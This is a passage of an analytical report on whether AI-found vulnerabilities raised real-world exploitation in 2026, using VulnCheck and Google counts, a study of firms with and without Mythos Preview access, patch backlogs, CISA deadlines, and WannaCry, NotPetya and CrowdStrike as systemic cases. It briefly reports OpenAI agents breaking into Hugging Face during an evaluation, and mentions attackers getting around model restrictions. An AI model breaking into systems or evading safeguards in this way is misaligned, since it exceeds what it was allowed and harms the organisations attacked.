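In May 2026, Google announced that hackers had used an AI model to find an unknown flaw and build an exploit for it, which they planned to use in a mass attack. According to a Fortune item quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google thought its "proactive counter discovery" may have prevented the attack and did not believe the hackers had used its Gemini model. If the attack never took place, the flaw should not be counted as exploited.

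In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. This shows that AI can compromise a real company, but it does not show that criminals are using AI to do so.

In November, Google reported a more automated tool in its announcement *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The tool turned security patches into exploits without human involvement, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). News accounts differ on what the tool had already done. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) say it had already attacked flaws. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes it more cautiously as "designed to" generate exploits. Google also used the announcement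 to promote its AI security product.

The tool is unsurprising, since Mythos Preview had done the same work in Anthropic's tests by June. The tool suggests that attackers have begun to automate turning patches into exploits, but one example is not enough to tell how often they do so.

### Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026

Garrity counted 495 flaws, of any age, for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June 2026. That was 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while new CVEs rose 45 percent. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs at 1.4 percent, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier.

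The Zero Day Clock project shows these two counts side by side but deliberately doesn't calculate a ratio between them. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which increases the number of records even if nobody finds more flaws. The project counted 674 newly listed exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or 84 a month. VulnCheck's total averages 83 a month, but this is weak confirmation because the project uses VulnCheck's catalog as a source.

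The 10 percent rise is only about 45 flaws. Patchstack, a company that specialises in the website software WordPress, was the first to report 70 of the 495, so a change in its reporting alone could create or hide a rise of that size. A third of the exploited flaws were in WordPress plugins and other programs for managing websites. Garrity links much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack and two similar companies, which began assigning many more CVE identifiers to plugins.

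The number of flaws that attackers use soon after publication is more informative, because it should rise first if AI helped attackers turn patches into exploits within hours. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 showed evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Garrity groups flaws by half-year, so the earlier figures presumably cover half-years too. This is the best evidence in VulnCheck's data against a sudden jump in exploitation by June.

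The median delay between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the share of flaws under attack by the day of publication also fell, from 29 percent to 23 percent, and the number exploited within a month barely changed. The drop in the median must therefore come from flaws that attackers first exploited more than a month after publication.

A small number of flaws could have lowered the median from 120 to 80 days. Half of the 495, or about 250, had evidence of exploitation within 80 days, and roughly 200 of those had it within the first 31. The rest average only about one flaw per day. Assuming a similar rate just after day 80, the median would fall this far if about 40 more flaws than before, or 8 percent of the total, were exploited within four months. The surge of new CVEs could have had this effect by giving attackers a larger number of recent flaws to choose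 from, even if they worked no faster.

### Whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds

Garrity also looked up 1,061 flaws that public records credit AI with finding, and found evidence that 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, had been exploited. That is close to the overall ratio of 1.4 percent, and Garrity concluded that flaws found by AI are no more likely to attract attackers than others.

The two percentages measure different things, however. The 1.3 percent is the share of the AI-found flaws that attackers have used so far. The 1.4 percent is the number of all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, divided by the number of new CVEs. It is fairer to compare the 1.3 percent with the share of all recent CVEs that attackers have already used. VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the half-year, so the 200 exploited within a month are about 0.6 percent of them. By that comparison,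 the AI-found flaws look about twice as likely to be exploited, though some of them had been public for longer than a month. Because attackers have used only 14 of the AI-found flaws, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent.

A higher rate would not be surprising, because researchers point AI at important software. According to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine (remote code execution), compared with 26 percent of other flaws.

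One of the 14 was probably a flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust, because Garrity lists the company's products among those affected. Hacktron AI, an automated research agent, found a BeyondTrust flaw that became public in February 2026. One group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more groups were using it within a week. Flaws that defenders find can lead to attacks once they are public, whether or not the attackers use AI. Google treats such cases as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

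Hardly any of Anthropic's own discoveries have led to known attacks. Garrity could trace 126 published CVEs to them, and attackers had used one.

### Why Google counted a faster rise

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers January 2025 to August 2026. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose 67 percent, from 10.6 to 17.6. The subheading of Woollacott's news article *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) puts the increase at "almost 100%", but the figures in its text give about 70 percent.

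Google counts flaws that became public and came under attack within the same period, according to Greig's (2026) article about the report. VulnCheck also counts older flaws that attackers use for the first time. The table gives both sets of figures as monthly averages where possible. The n-day figures are Google's average total minus its average number of zero-days.

| Count | Earlier period | 2026 | Change |
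|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, flaws of any age | About 75 a month (second half of 2025) | 83 a month (to June) | +10% |
| VulnCheck, exploited within 31 days | 194 (2025) | About 200 (first half) | +3% |
| Google, all exploited flaws | 10.6 a month (2025) | 17.6 a month (to August) | +67% |
| Google, zero-days | 8 a month | 11 a month | +38% |
| Google, n-days | About 2.6 a month | About 6.6 a month | About +150% |
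| Google, exploited flaws it rates High Risk | 2.3 a month | 9.4 a month | About fourfold |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain Google's increase. At the 2025 rate, Google would have recorded about 85 flaws in eight months, and random variation would rarely take that above 110. The shorter period in 2026 doesn't explain the increase either, because flaws published in those eight months had less time to come under attack than those published in a full year, which should have lowered the count.

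The difference in definitions explains only part of the disagreement with VulnCheck. VulnCheck's total includes old flaws, which could hide an increase among new ones, but its 31-day count includes only new flaws, and it stayed flat. Google's figures also include July and August, when attacks may have increased. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* reports that Google recorded 22 zero-days in August, twice the year's monthly average (Mascellino, 2026).

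The firms also seem to detect different attacks. By June, VulnCheck had recorded about 200 flaws exploited within a month of publication. Google's count reached 141 only in August, even though its definition allows more time. Google probably misses many attacks on small products such as WordPress plugins and sees more of the attacks on large organisations. If attackers used more flaws in corporate software and fewer in plugins, Google's count would rise while VulnCheck's stayed level.

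Rapid7's (2026) narrower count, which covers only newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores, had already doubled, from 71 exploited flaws in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Mythos Preview did not yet exist, and VulnCheck's count of early exploitation did not change between those years. Google's 2026 increase could therefore be a similar swing. Google's report has only one earlier year for comparison, which is not enough to show how much its count normally varies.

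Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. By the averages in the table, they account for about four of the seven additional flaws a month. Google raised the possibility that attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse patches and published code than to discover new zero-days. The growth in n-days is consistent with that, because AI models are cheapest and most reliable when they start from a known flaw. A simpler explanation would also fit. Attackers had more published flaws to choose from, as monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

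The number of exploited flaws that Google rates High Risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Greig that attackers can usually exploit such flaws reliably and on a wide scale. This increase may therefore matter more than the total. But Google's own analysts assign the ratings, and they may rate a flaw higher when they know somebody is attacking it. The number of High Risk flaws disclosed each month also grew, from 131 in January to 350 in August.

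### Zero-days by year

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 that Google has recorded each year since 2021. An average of 11 a month would mean about 88 from January to August 2026, almost as many as in the whole of 2025. Even if that rate halved for the remaining four months, the year would end at about 110, the highest total in the series.

Leaving out August, which was unusual, makes little difference. The other seven months averaged about 9.4 zero-days each, a rate that would still give more than 110 over a full year. The 2026 total will therefore probably be slightly above the earlier range. One such year would not establish a step change, and better detection could explain the increase. Google also warns that its past totals may change as investigators discover older incidents.

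### Comparing firms with and without Mythos Preview

None of these counts can isolate the effect of AI, because software, attackers and record-keeping all changed in 2026. Mosk compared firms that had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview with firms that Anthropic had barred. Thirteen large US firms had access: Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners from April, and IBM from May. Anthropic's terms had barred the other 267 firms, all Chinese and including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, from all of its models since 2025.

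Mosk's method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed. Suppose firms with access to the model disclosed 100 flaws a month before the launch and 250 afterwards, while firms without it went from 50 to 60. The first group's disclosures grew by a factor of 2.5 and the second's by 1.2, so access accounts for a factor of 2.5 / 1.2, or about 2.1. Dividing by the second group's growth adjusts for whatever raised disclosures everywhere, and using growth rather than totals adjusts for the first group having always disclosed more.

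This works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. Nobody can observe that directly, but Mosk found no clear sign that the groups had been drifting apart before the model's launch. Mosk also repeated the calculation with an imaginary launch in April 2025, when there should have been no effect, and found none.

Firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms in the six months after the launch, or roughly 36 more flaws a month for each firm. Microsoft went from an average of 100 flaws a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google from 70 to 671, while the Linux Foundation stayed at about nine. Disclosures of high-impact flaws grew even faster, by a factor of about 2.5.

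Most of these flaws also seem to be new discoveries, not old reports the firms had held back. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. After the launch, the average firm's own staff found about 32 of its published flaws a month, up from four.

Other models may explain some of the effect. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use it either. When Mosk separated the two launches, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 60 percent. Mosk also compared the thirteen firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, and found a smaller, less certain increase of about 40 percent. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

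Outside researchers moved to other software. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had received credit for finding a flaw in 2024 and did not work for a firm with access. Those who had worked only on the thirteen firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that software after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in software from other firms outside China. Some of the drop may continue an earlier decline. If the rest is a response to Mythos Preview, software whose makers had no access also became somewhat safer, because more people were checking it.

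### Whether fixes kept up

A surge of discoveries could help attackers if vendors took longer to fix each flaw. Mosk tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and records the date. The firms with access did not become slower than other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Before the launch, these firms typically took about 110 days to fix a reported flaw and fixed only 28 percent within 90 days.

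Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, which package other people's programs for Linux users, also kept pace, still releasing fixes for these firms' flaws a median of one day after publication.

Both measures leave out the flaws most likely to reveal a bottleneck. The Zero Day Initiative publishes a notice only after the vendor has released a fix, so its data omit reports still waiting for one in October. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found in the first weeks, so many flaws may still be waiting for a fix. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

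### Why the exploited share fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the thirteen firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, mostly because the number of published flaws grew rather than because attackers exploited fewer.

Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws a month and attackers use two of them. If a better search tool raises disclosures to 220 and attackers still use two, the share used falls from 2 percent to 0.9 percent. For the thirteen firms, attackers used about 6.5 of each month's flaws within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

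Dilution affects zero-days in particular. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody catches an attacker using it, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code is usually not linked to any attack. Adding thousands of such flaws almost inevitably lowers the zero-day share. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should fall too, but it did not change measurably. Mosk notes that it may be too soon to see a fall, because by April attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer.

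The Exploit Prediction Scoring System gave the extra flaws about the same chance of exploitation as earlier ones, which implied that attacks should rise with disclosures. Public exploit code for the thirteen firms' flaws rose by about two-thirds relative to the 26 large firms, roughly in line with disclosures. Yet attackers did not measurably exploit more flaws. This suggests that their main limit for these products was something other than the supply of exploits, such as the time to carry out attacks or ways to profit from them. But published code often only demonstrates a flaw, and attackers may still lack reliable exploits.

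### How large a rise Mosk could have missed

A finding of "no change" is more informative when it rules out a wider range of changes. The table therefore gives Mosk's estimates as percentages, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the published standard errors. For the number of exploited flaws, Mosk relied on the comparison with the 26 large firms because attackers had used too few of the Chinese firms' flaws.

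| Flaws counted | Estimated change | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Exploited within two months | −20% | −61% to +63% |
| Exploited within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
| Zero-days | −29% | −73% to +84% |
| N-days exploited within three months | −20% | −78% to +191% |

Mosk concludes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks, which holds for zero-days and for the two-month and three-month totals. But exploitation within a month could have more than doubled, and exploitation of n-days could have nearly tripled. A tool for turning patches into exploits should affect these attacks most. The ranges are wide because exploited flaws are rare and because this comparison covers only flaws published in April and May, the first two months after the launch. They may still be too narrow, because the treated group has only thirteen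 firms.

The method also cannot detect a rise in attacks that affects both groups of firms equally. If AI had helped attackers exploit twice as many flaws in each group, the two increases would cancel out and Mosk would have found no effect. The study tests only whether giving defenders Mythos Preview exposed their products to more attacks than other firms' products. Mosk found no sign of a large effect, which is a point in favour of Project Glasswing.

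### No rise, too early, or not yet detected

The main evidence against a sudden jump in attacks is VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days, which covers many products and gives every flaw the same amount of time. The count had hardly changed by June 2026, as one would expect if attackers already had more usable exploits than they needed. The main evidence for a jump comes from Google, whose figures show a clear increase in the exploitation of newly disclosed flaws, especially dangerous ones, though nobody has established that AI caused it.

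It may be too early to see a rise in attacks. Mosk's counts of exploited flaws include only flaws published through May, while VulnCheck's counts end in June and Google's in August. Throughout that time, the best models were restricted or had safeguards against misuse, and open-weight models were still less capable. The flat counts therefore come from a period when defenders had better models than most attackers.

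Still, attackers who got around GPT-5.5's restrictions could have used it for most of the period. OpenAI released the model to the public in April, and on the ExploitGym test it built exploits for 120 flaws, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. The flat counts are therefore some evidence that access to a good model does not lead to a wave of attacks within two or three months. They are much weaker evidence about attackers who can run such a model without restrictions.

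Slow detection could also be hiding an increase. Mosk found that the median first evidence of an attack came on the day of publication for the thirteen firms' exploited flaws, but 175 days after publication for those of Chinese firms, many of them in routers and cameras. If attackers began using AI against such devices in the spring of 2026, much of the evidence would appear only in the autumn or winter. Catalogs also miss many attacks. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

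Delays of this length could hide a moderate rise in attacks, but a very large rise should already be visible. Among exploited flaws from vendors outside Mosk's comparison groups, two-thirds had evidence of an attack within 90 days of publication. If attackers had used three times as many new flaws in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, VulnCheck would probably have recorded many more than 200 cases of early exploitation by the end of June. This reasoning would not cover attackers who quietly used undisclosed flaws against a few victims who had not noticed.

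The three readings could all be partly right. The data up to mid-2026 are hard to reconcile with a general surge in the number of flaws that attackers use, but they are consistent with a smaller rise in attacks on serious, recently patched flaws. Google reports such a rise, and the tool it described in November would produce one.

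## How many separate break-ins become systemic damage

Break-ins threaten systemic damage when many victims fail at the same time. This is more likely when fixes reach users so slowly that many of them are vulnerable at once, and when many organisations rely on the same software or supplier. More break-ins alone do not make the harm systemic. If attackers hit twice as many companies, but the companies are unrelated and are hit at different times, insurers can raise their premiums and response firms can hire more staff.

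A standard formula shows how much more failing together matters than volume. If n insured companies each have a chance p of a serious break-in this year, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the number of claims has a standard deviation of

√( n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) ρ] )

In the earlier example of 10,000 insured companies with independent break-ins, the insurer expects 100 claims, with a standard deviation of about 10. If each company's chance of a break-in doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the insurer expects 200 claims with a standard deviation of about 14, and can plan for that. But if the chance stays at 1 percent and the correlation between break-ins rises from zero to 0.01, the average is still 100 and the standard deviation rises to about 100. Some years would then have several hundred claims.

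### How slowly fixes reach users

In its annual analysis of data breaches, the US telecoms company Verizon (2026) reported that 31 percent began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, up from 20 percent a year earlier (according to Pesoli and colleagues). Exploitation overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. A drop in other kinds of breach could also raise this share, but the number of other breaches would have had to fall by 44 percent to explain the whole increase.

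Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) blames the trend on slow patching. Verizon's press release links it to AI, but the breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, which the article notes was before the surge in AI vulnerability research. The 13,000 organisations in the data had completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only completed fixes, so the typical flaw stayed open for longer than 43 days. In Mandiant's data for 2023, attackers were already using more than half of the exploited n-days within a month of the patch's release.

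Verizon attributes slow patching to "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them", according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). AI has since found thousands more. The software makers with access to Mythos Preview did not become slower at fixing each flaw, so users' delays in installing the fixes may now matter more.

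### Why some organisations patch late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor login. A small shop without such a policy may still patch within days if its computers update automatically, but the figures suggest that most businesses give patching little thought.

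Neglecting security can make financial sense. Most small companies escape attack, as Florêncio and Herley showed, and a company that loses its customers' data often bears only part of the cost. Murphy and Stone predict that AI will make it worthwhile to attack companies that criminals used to ignore, though they concede that damaging attacks have so far been remarkably rare.

Large companies can lag too. In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious flaw and a fix. Within days, staff at the US credit agency Equifax patched the systems they knew about, but they missed one old application. Intruders got in through it on 13 May and copied records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed in late July. The company had relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Years earlier, its own auditors had recommended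 a full inventory and automatic patching.

Routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network often stay in use after the manufacturer has stopped issuing fixes. CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warns that state-backed attackers use these devices to get into newer systems. CISA therefore issued directive BOD 26-02, which binds only US civilian agencies. It orders them to list such devices within three months and to replace those already past their support date within a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*.

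### When fixes arrive faster than people can install them

Suppose the IT department of a hospital group can test and install 150 urgent fixes a month. (The numbers are invented.) While 140 arrive, it keeps up. Then AI-assisted discovery raises the number to 200, and 50 more are left waiting every month. If a fixes arrive each month and staff can install c of them, in order of arrival, then after t months

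backlog = (a − c) × t, and the wait for a new fix = (a − c) × t / c months

| Time since arrivals rose to 200 a month | Fixes waiting | Wait for a new fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 10 days |
| 6 months | 300 | 2 months |
| 12 months | 600 | 4 months |
| 24 months | 1,200 | 8 months |

If staff can fix 150 flaws a month, an increase from 100 new flaws a month to 140 makes them busier but causes no lasting delay. An increase to 180 would add 30 flaws to the backlog every month for as long as it lasted.

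The hospitals' risk also grows even if attackers don't improve. If each fix waiting to be installed carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a break-in per month, the total monthly risk is about 0.5 percent with 50 fixes waiting and about 6 percent with 600. Other hospitals that use the same software receive the same fixes, so they probably have many of the same unfixed flaws. An attacker who learns to exploit one of these flaws could then break into every hospital that still has it.

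Real backlogs can grow more slowly because one update often fixes many flaws. Microsoft's record update of July 2026 fixed 622. A hospital can also install more fixes by automating installation, though it may be unwilling to let a scanner or ventilator restart by itself. Sorting the fixes would also help. If 60 percent of the 200 monthly fixes could safely wait for the next major upgrade, staff would have only 80 a month to install and could work off the backlog.

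### The three-day deadline

CISA took this approach in its directive BOD 26-04 of 10 June 2026, partly because AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and an attack (CISA, 2026). For each flaw, agencies must ask whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether it would give them total or only partial control of the software. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out how the answers determine the deadline.

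| Answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Yes to at least three, counting total control as a yes | 3 days |
| In the catalog, with at most one other yes | 14 days |
| Not in the catalog, reachable from the internet, and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Not in the catalog, and either only reachable from the internet or automatable on an unreachable machine | 60 days |
| None, or only total control | Next major upgrade |

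A flaw can therefore get the three-day deadline before anyone is known to have exploited it. If a flaw in the catalog has that deadline and gives an attacker total control, agencies must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog for CISA, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA's Chris Butera says they can, and that CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours for this reason (AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*). The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that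 the directive provides no solution for flaws without a patch (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026).

Agencies have to meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. The 1 percent figure may also change. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, will require providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't. Under that assumption, every flaw that gives an attacker total control of an internet-facing machine has a three-day deadline. If AI got better at building exploits, the assumption would be true more often.

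### The monoculture argument

Late patching leaves many organisations vulnerable, but one attack can hit them all only if they run the same software. Geer, Bace and five other security specialists made this argument in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, published in 2003, a few months after the Slammer worm. They compared the world's dependence on Microsoft Windows to a field planted with a single crop. Identical computers have identical flaws, so an attack that works on one works on nearly all, and each infected machine can pass it on. They also blamed Microsoft for tying its products together in ways that made them more complex and harder for customers to replace. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

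The report was controversial from the start. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published it, and Geer lost his job at a security firm that worked for Microsoft. Scott Charney, then Microsoft's security strategist, replied that adding Linux would create only a "duoculture", which skilled attackers could easily handle. He argued that real diversity would require thousands of operating systems, which could hardly work together.

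Birman and Schneider made a more technical objection in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). Many break-ins exploit bad settings, and administrators make fewer mistakes if they have only one system to learn. For attacks that exploit software flaws, manufacturers can create diversity artificially, for example by arranging each computer's memory differently so that the same exploit fails on most machines.

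Software diversity makes the largest disasters rarer without lowering the average number of victims. Suppose 10,000 companies use one product, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that attackers exploit it at all of them. If half the companies switch to an unrelated product with the same risk, the average stays at 100 victims a year. But a typical disaster now hits 5,000 companies, about once in 50 years, and all 10,000 fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years. A company that needs both products to operate doesn't benefit, because the failure of either one can stop it.

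Diversity also protected targets because attackers had to put work into more than one exploit. AI weakens that protection by reducing the work each exploit takes, but the two products still have different flaws, which somebody has to find.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It used EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows file-sharing flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for years. Microsoft had released a fix in March, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit in April. The flaw was therefore an n-day by the time of the attack, although people often call it a zero-day.

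Within days, WannaCry had infected hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. The victims included the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, the carmaker Renault and Germany's railways. The US government blamed North Korea. Murphy and Stone cite total losses of more than $4 billion but only about $250,000 in ransom payments. The ransom came to less than 0.01 percent of the losses, a poor result for an attacker who wanted money.

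England's National Health Service was among the worst hit. The UK's National Audit Office (2017) found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and ambulances, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was more than 19,000. Emergency patients in five areas had to travel further. Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available.

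WannaCry meets the broader definition of systemic harm because one attack hit many organisations within hours and interrupted an essential service. But the NHS recovered within about a week. The health department put the cost at £92 million, most of it for repairing and improving computer systems afterwards. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6 percent, with no measurable rise in deaths.

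Part of the explanation is luck. WannaCry checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped if it did. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed the address in the code on the first afternoon and registered it, which halted most of the spread.

### NotPetya

Six weeks later, on 27 June, Russian military hackers released NotPetya. They had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used its update system to deliver the malware to its customers. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread automatically, partly with the same Windows exploit as WannaCry and partly with passwords it found in the memory of infected machines. One unpatched computer could therefore endanger patched ones. NotPetya demanded a ransom but had no working way to restore victims' files.

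NotPetya mainly targeted Ukraine, where it hit banks, ministries, hospitals and power companies, but it also reached multinationals with offices there. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), Greenberg reported a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx's European subsidiary TNT $400 million, and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. These three losses make up less than a sixth of the total, and the White House did not publish a breakdown, so the $10 billion estimate is only rough.

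Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days. It could rebuild its network only because one copy of a crucial database had survived, in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it. Meanwhile lorries queued at its port terminals because nobody could tell what was in the containers.

NotPetya also harmed companies it never infected. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) compared customers of the infected firms with similar companies. They estimated that the customers' combined profits fell four times as much as those of the infected firms. Customers with few alternative suppliers were hit hardest. An estimate that counts only infected companies can therefore miss most of the loss.

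Insurers changed their terms as a result. Several refused to pay for NotPetya, arguing that it was an act of war, and Merck spent years in court before settling. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers are no longer willing to absorb losses from the attacks they exclude, even if the economy as a whole still can.

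Neither group of attackers seems to have chosen most of its victims. Other attackers have also misjudged the consequences of their attacks, and even those who want to avoid a crisis can start one. After a ransomware attack in 2021 led the operator of the Colonial pipeline to shut off much of the fuel supply to the US East Coast, the gang responsible denied having meant to cause a shortage.

### The CrowdStrike outage

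Damage can spread widely through a shared supplier even when no attacker is involved. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that made Windows computers crash, and crash again each time they restarted. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate, which is many times the number WannaCry infected.

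That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres had to stop work or go back to paper. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of that.

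CrowdStrike knew the cause within hours, but people had to repair most machines by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99 percent of the affected machines working again. An attacker who hijacked the same update system could have erased the machines, and would not have withdrawn the file as CrowdStrike did.

The outage also shows a drawback of faster patching. Automatic updates shorten the time a flaw stays open, but they also deliver a faulty or infected update to everyone at once. Software makers can reduce this risk by updating a small group of machines first, as CrowdStrike has since begun to do for the type of file that caused the outage. However, each added stage gives attackers more time to study the fix and attack machines that don't have it yet.

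Dependence on outside suppliers seems to be growing. Verizon reported that third parties were involved in 48 percent of breaches, up from about 30 percent a year earlier. Most of these breaches are ordinary thefts, but some suppliers have thousands of customers.

### How regulators and insurers model a systemic event

Regulators mostly define systemic cyber risk by its consequences. The ESRB's 2020 report described four stages: the conditions that make a system vulnerable, the shock, amplification, and an event that the system can't absorb. In finance, amplification works through money and trust as well as computers. In 2026 the ESRB warned about frontier AI models, which could make the initial shock more likely.

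In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022), Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated amplification by using payment records to simulate a day on which one large bank could receive payments but not send any. Money would pile up there, and other banks would run short. If the victim were one of the five most active banks, the shortage would affect 38 percent of the network on average. They found that an attack on a service provider shared by many smaller banks could also cause serious disruption.

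Insurers usually estimate the cost of a hypothetical scenario. *Counting the cost*, a 2017 Lloyd's study, describes an analyst who loses a report about an undisclosed flaw in an operating system with a 45 percent market share. Criminals buy the report and write exploits. Lloyd's put the average loss at $9.7 billion for a large event and $28.7 billion for an extreme one, of which insurance would cover about 7 percent. In 2023 Lloyd's modelled an attack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with outcomes ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

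An older estimate, in Weaver and Paxson's *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), covers only a worm. They added up the lost working time, lost data and repairs that would follow a well-funded attack on widely used Windows services. They estimated $50 billion or more in direct damage to the United States, but called the figure speculative. WannaCry and NotPetya later attacked one such service and together cost perhaps $14 billion worldwide, though neither carried out the full attack described in the paper.

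The estimates range from $10 billion to $16 trillion largely because they measure different things. Weaver and Paxson estimated direct damage, while the payments scenario measures lost economic growth. Even $3.5 trillion would be less than 1 percent of the world's output over five years. None of the models can be based on a real event of the size it describes, so they are more useful for finding weak points than for predicting losses.

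### The case that losses remain absorbable

NotPetya, the worst cyberattack on record, cost less than a tenth as much as Hurricane Harvey, which caused about $125 billion in damage the same year. The companies NotPetya hit survived. In April 2024 the International Monetary Fund said that no cyber incident had yet been systemic for the financial system, but it also found that the most extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. In Verizon's latest data, 69 percent of ransomware victims did not pay, so in that respect victims are coping better.

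A recent scare also ended better than many people feared. In October 2026, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, were leaked. Researchers at the security firm Wiz said the flaws affected 70 percent of the internet (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). Attempts to exploit them began on 17 October, four days before the patches, and large numbers followed soon after the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The PHP project no longer fixes version 8.1 or earlier. Hundreds of websites went offline as concern grew (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*).

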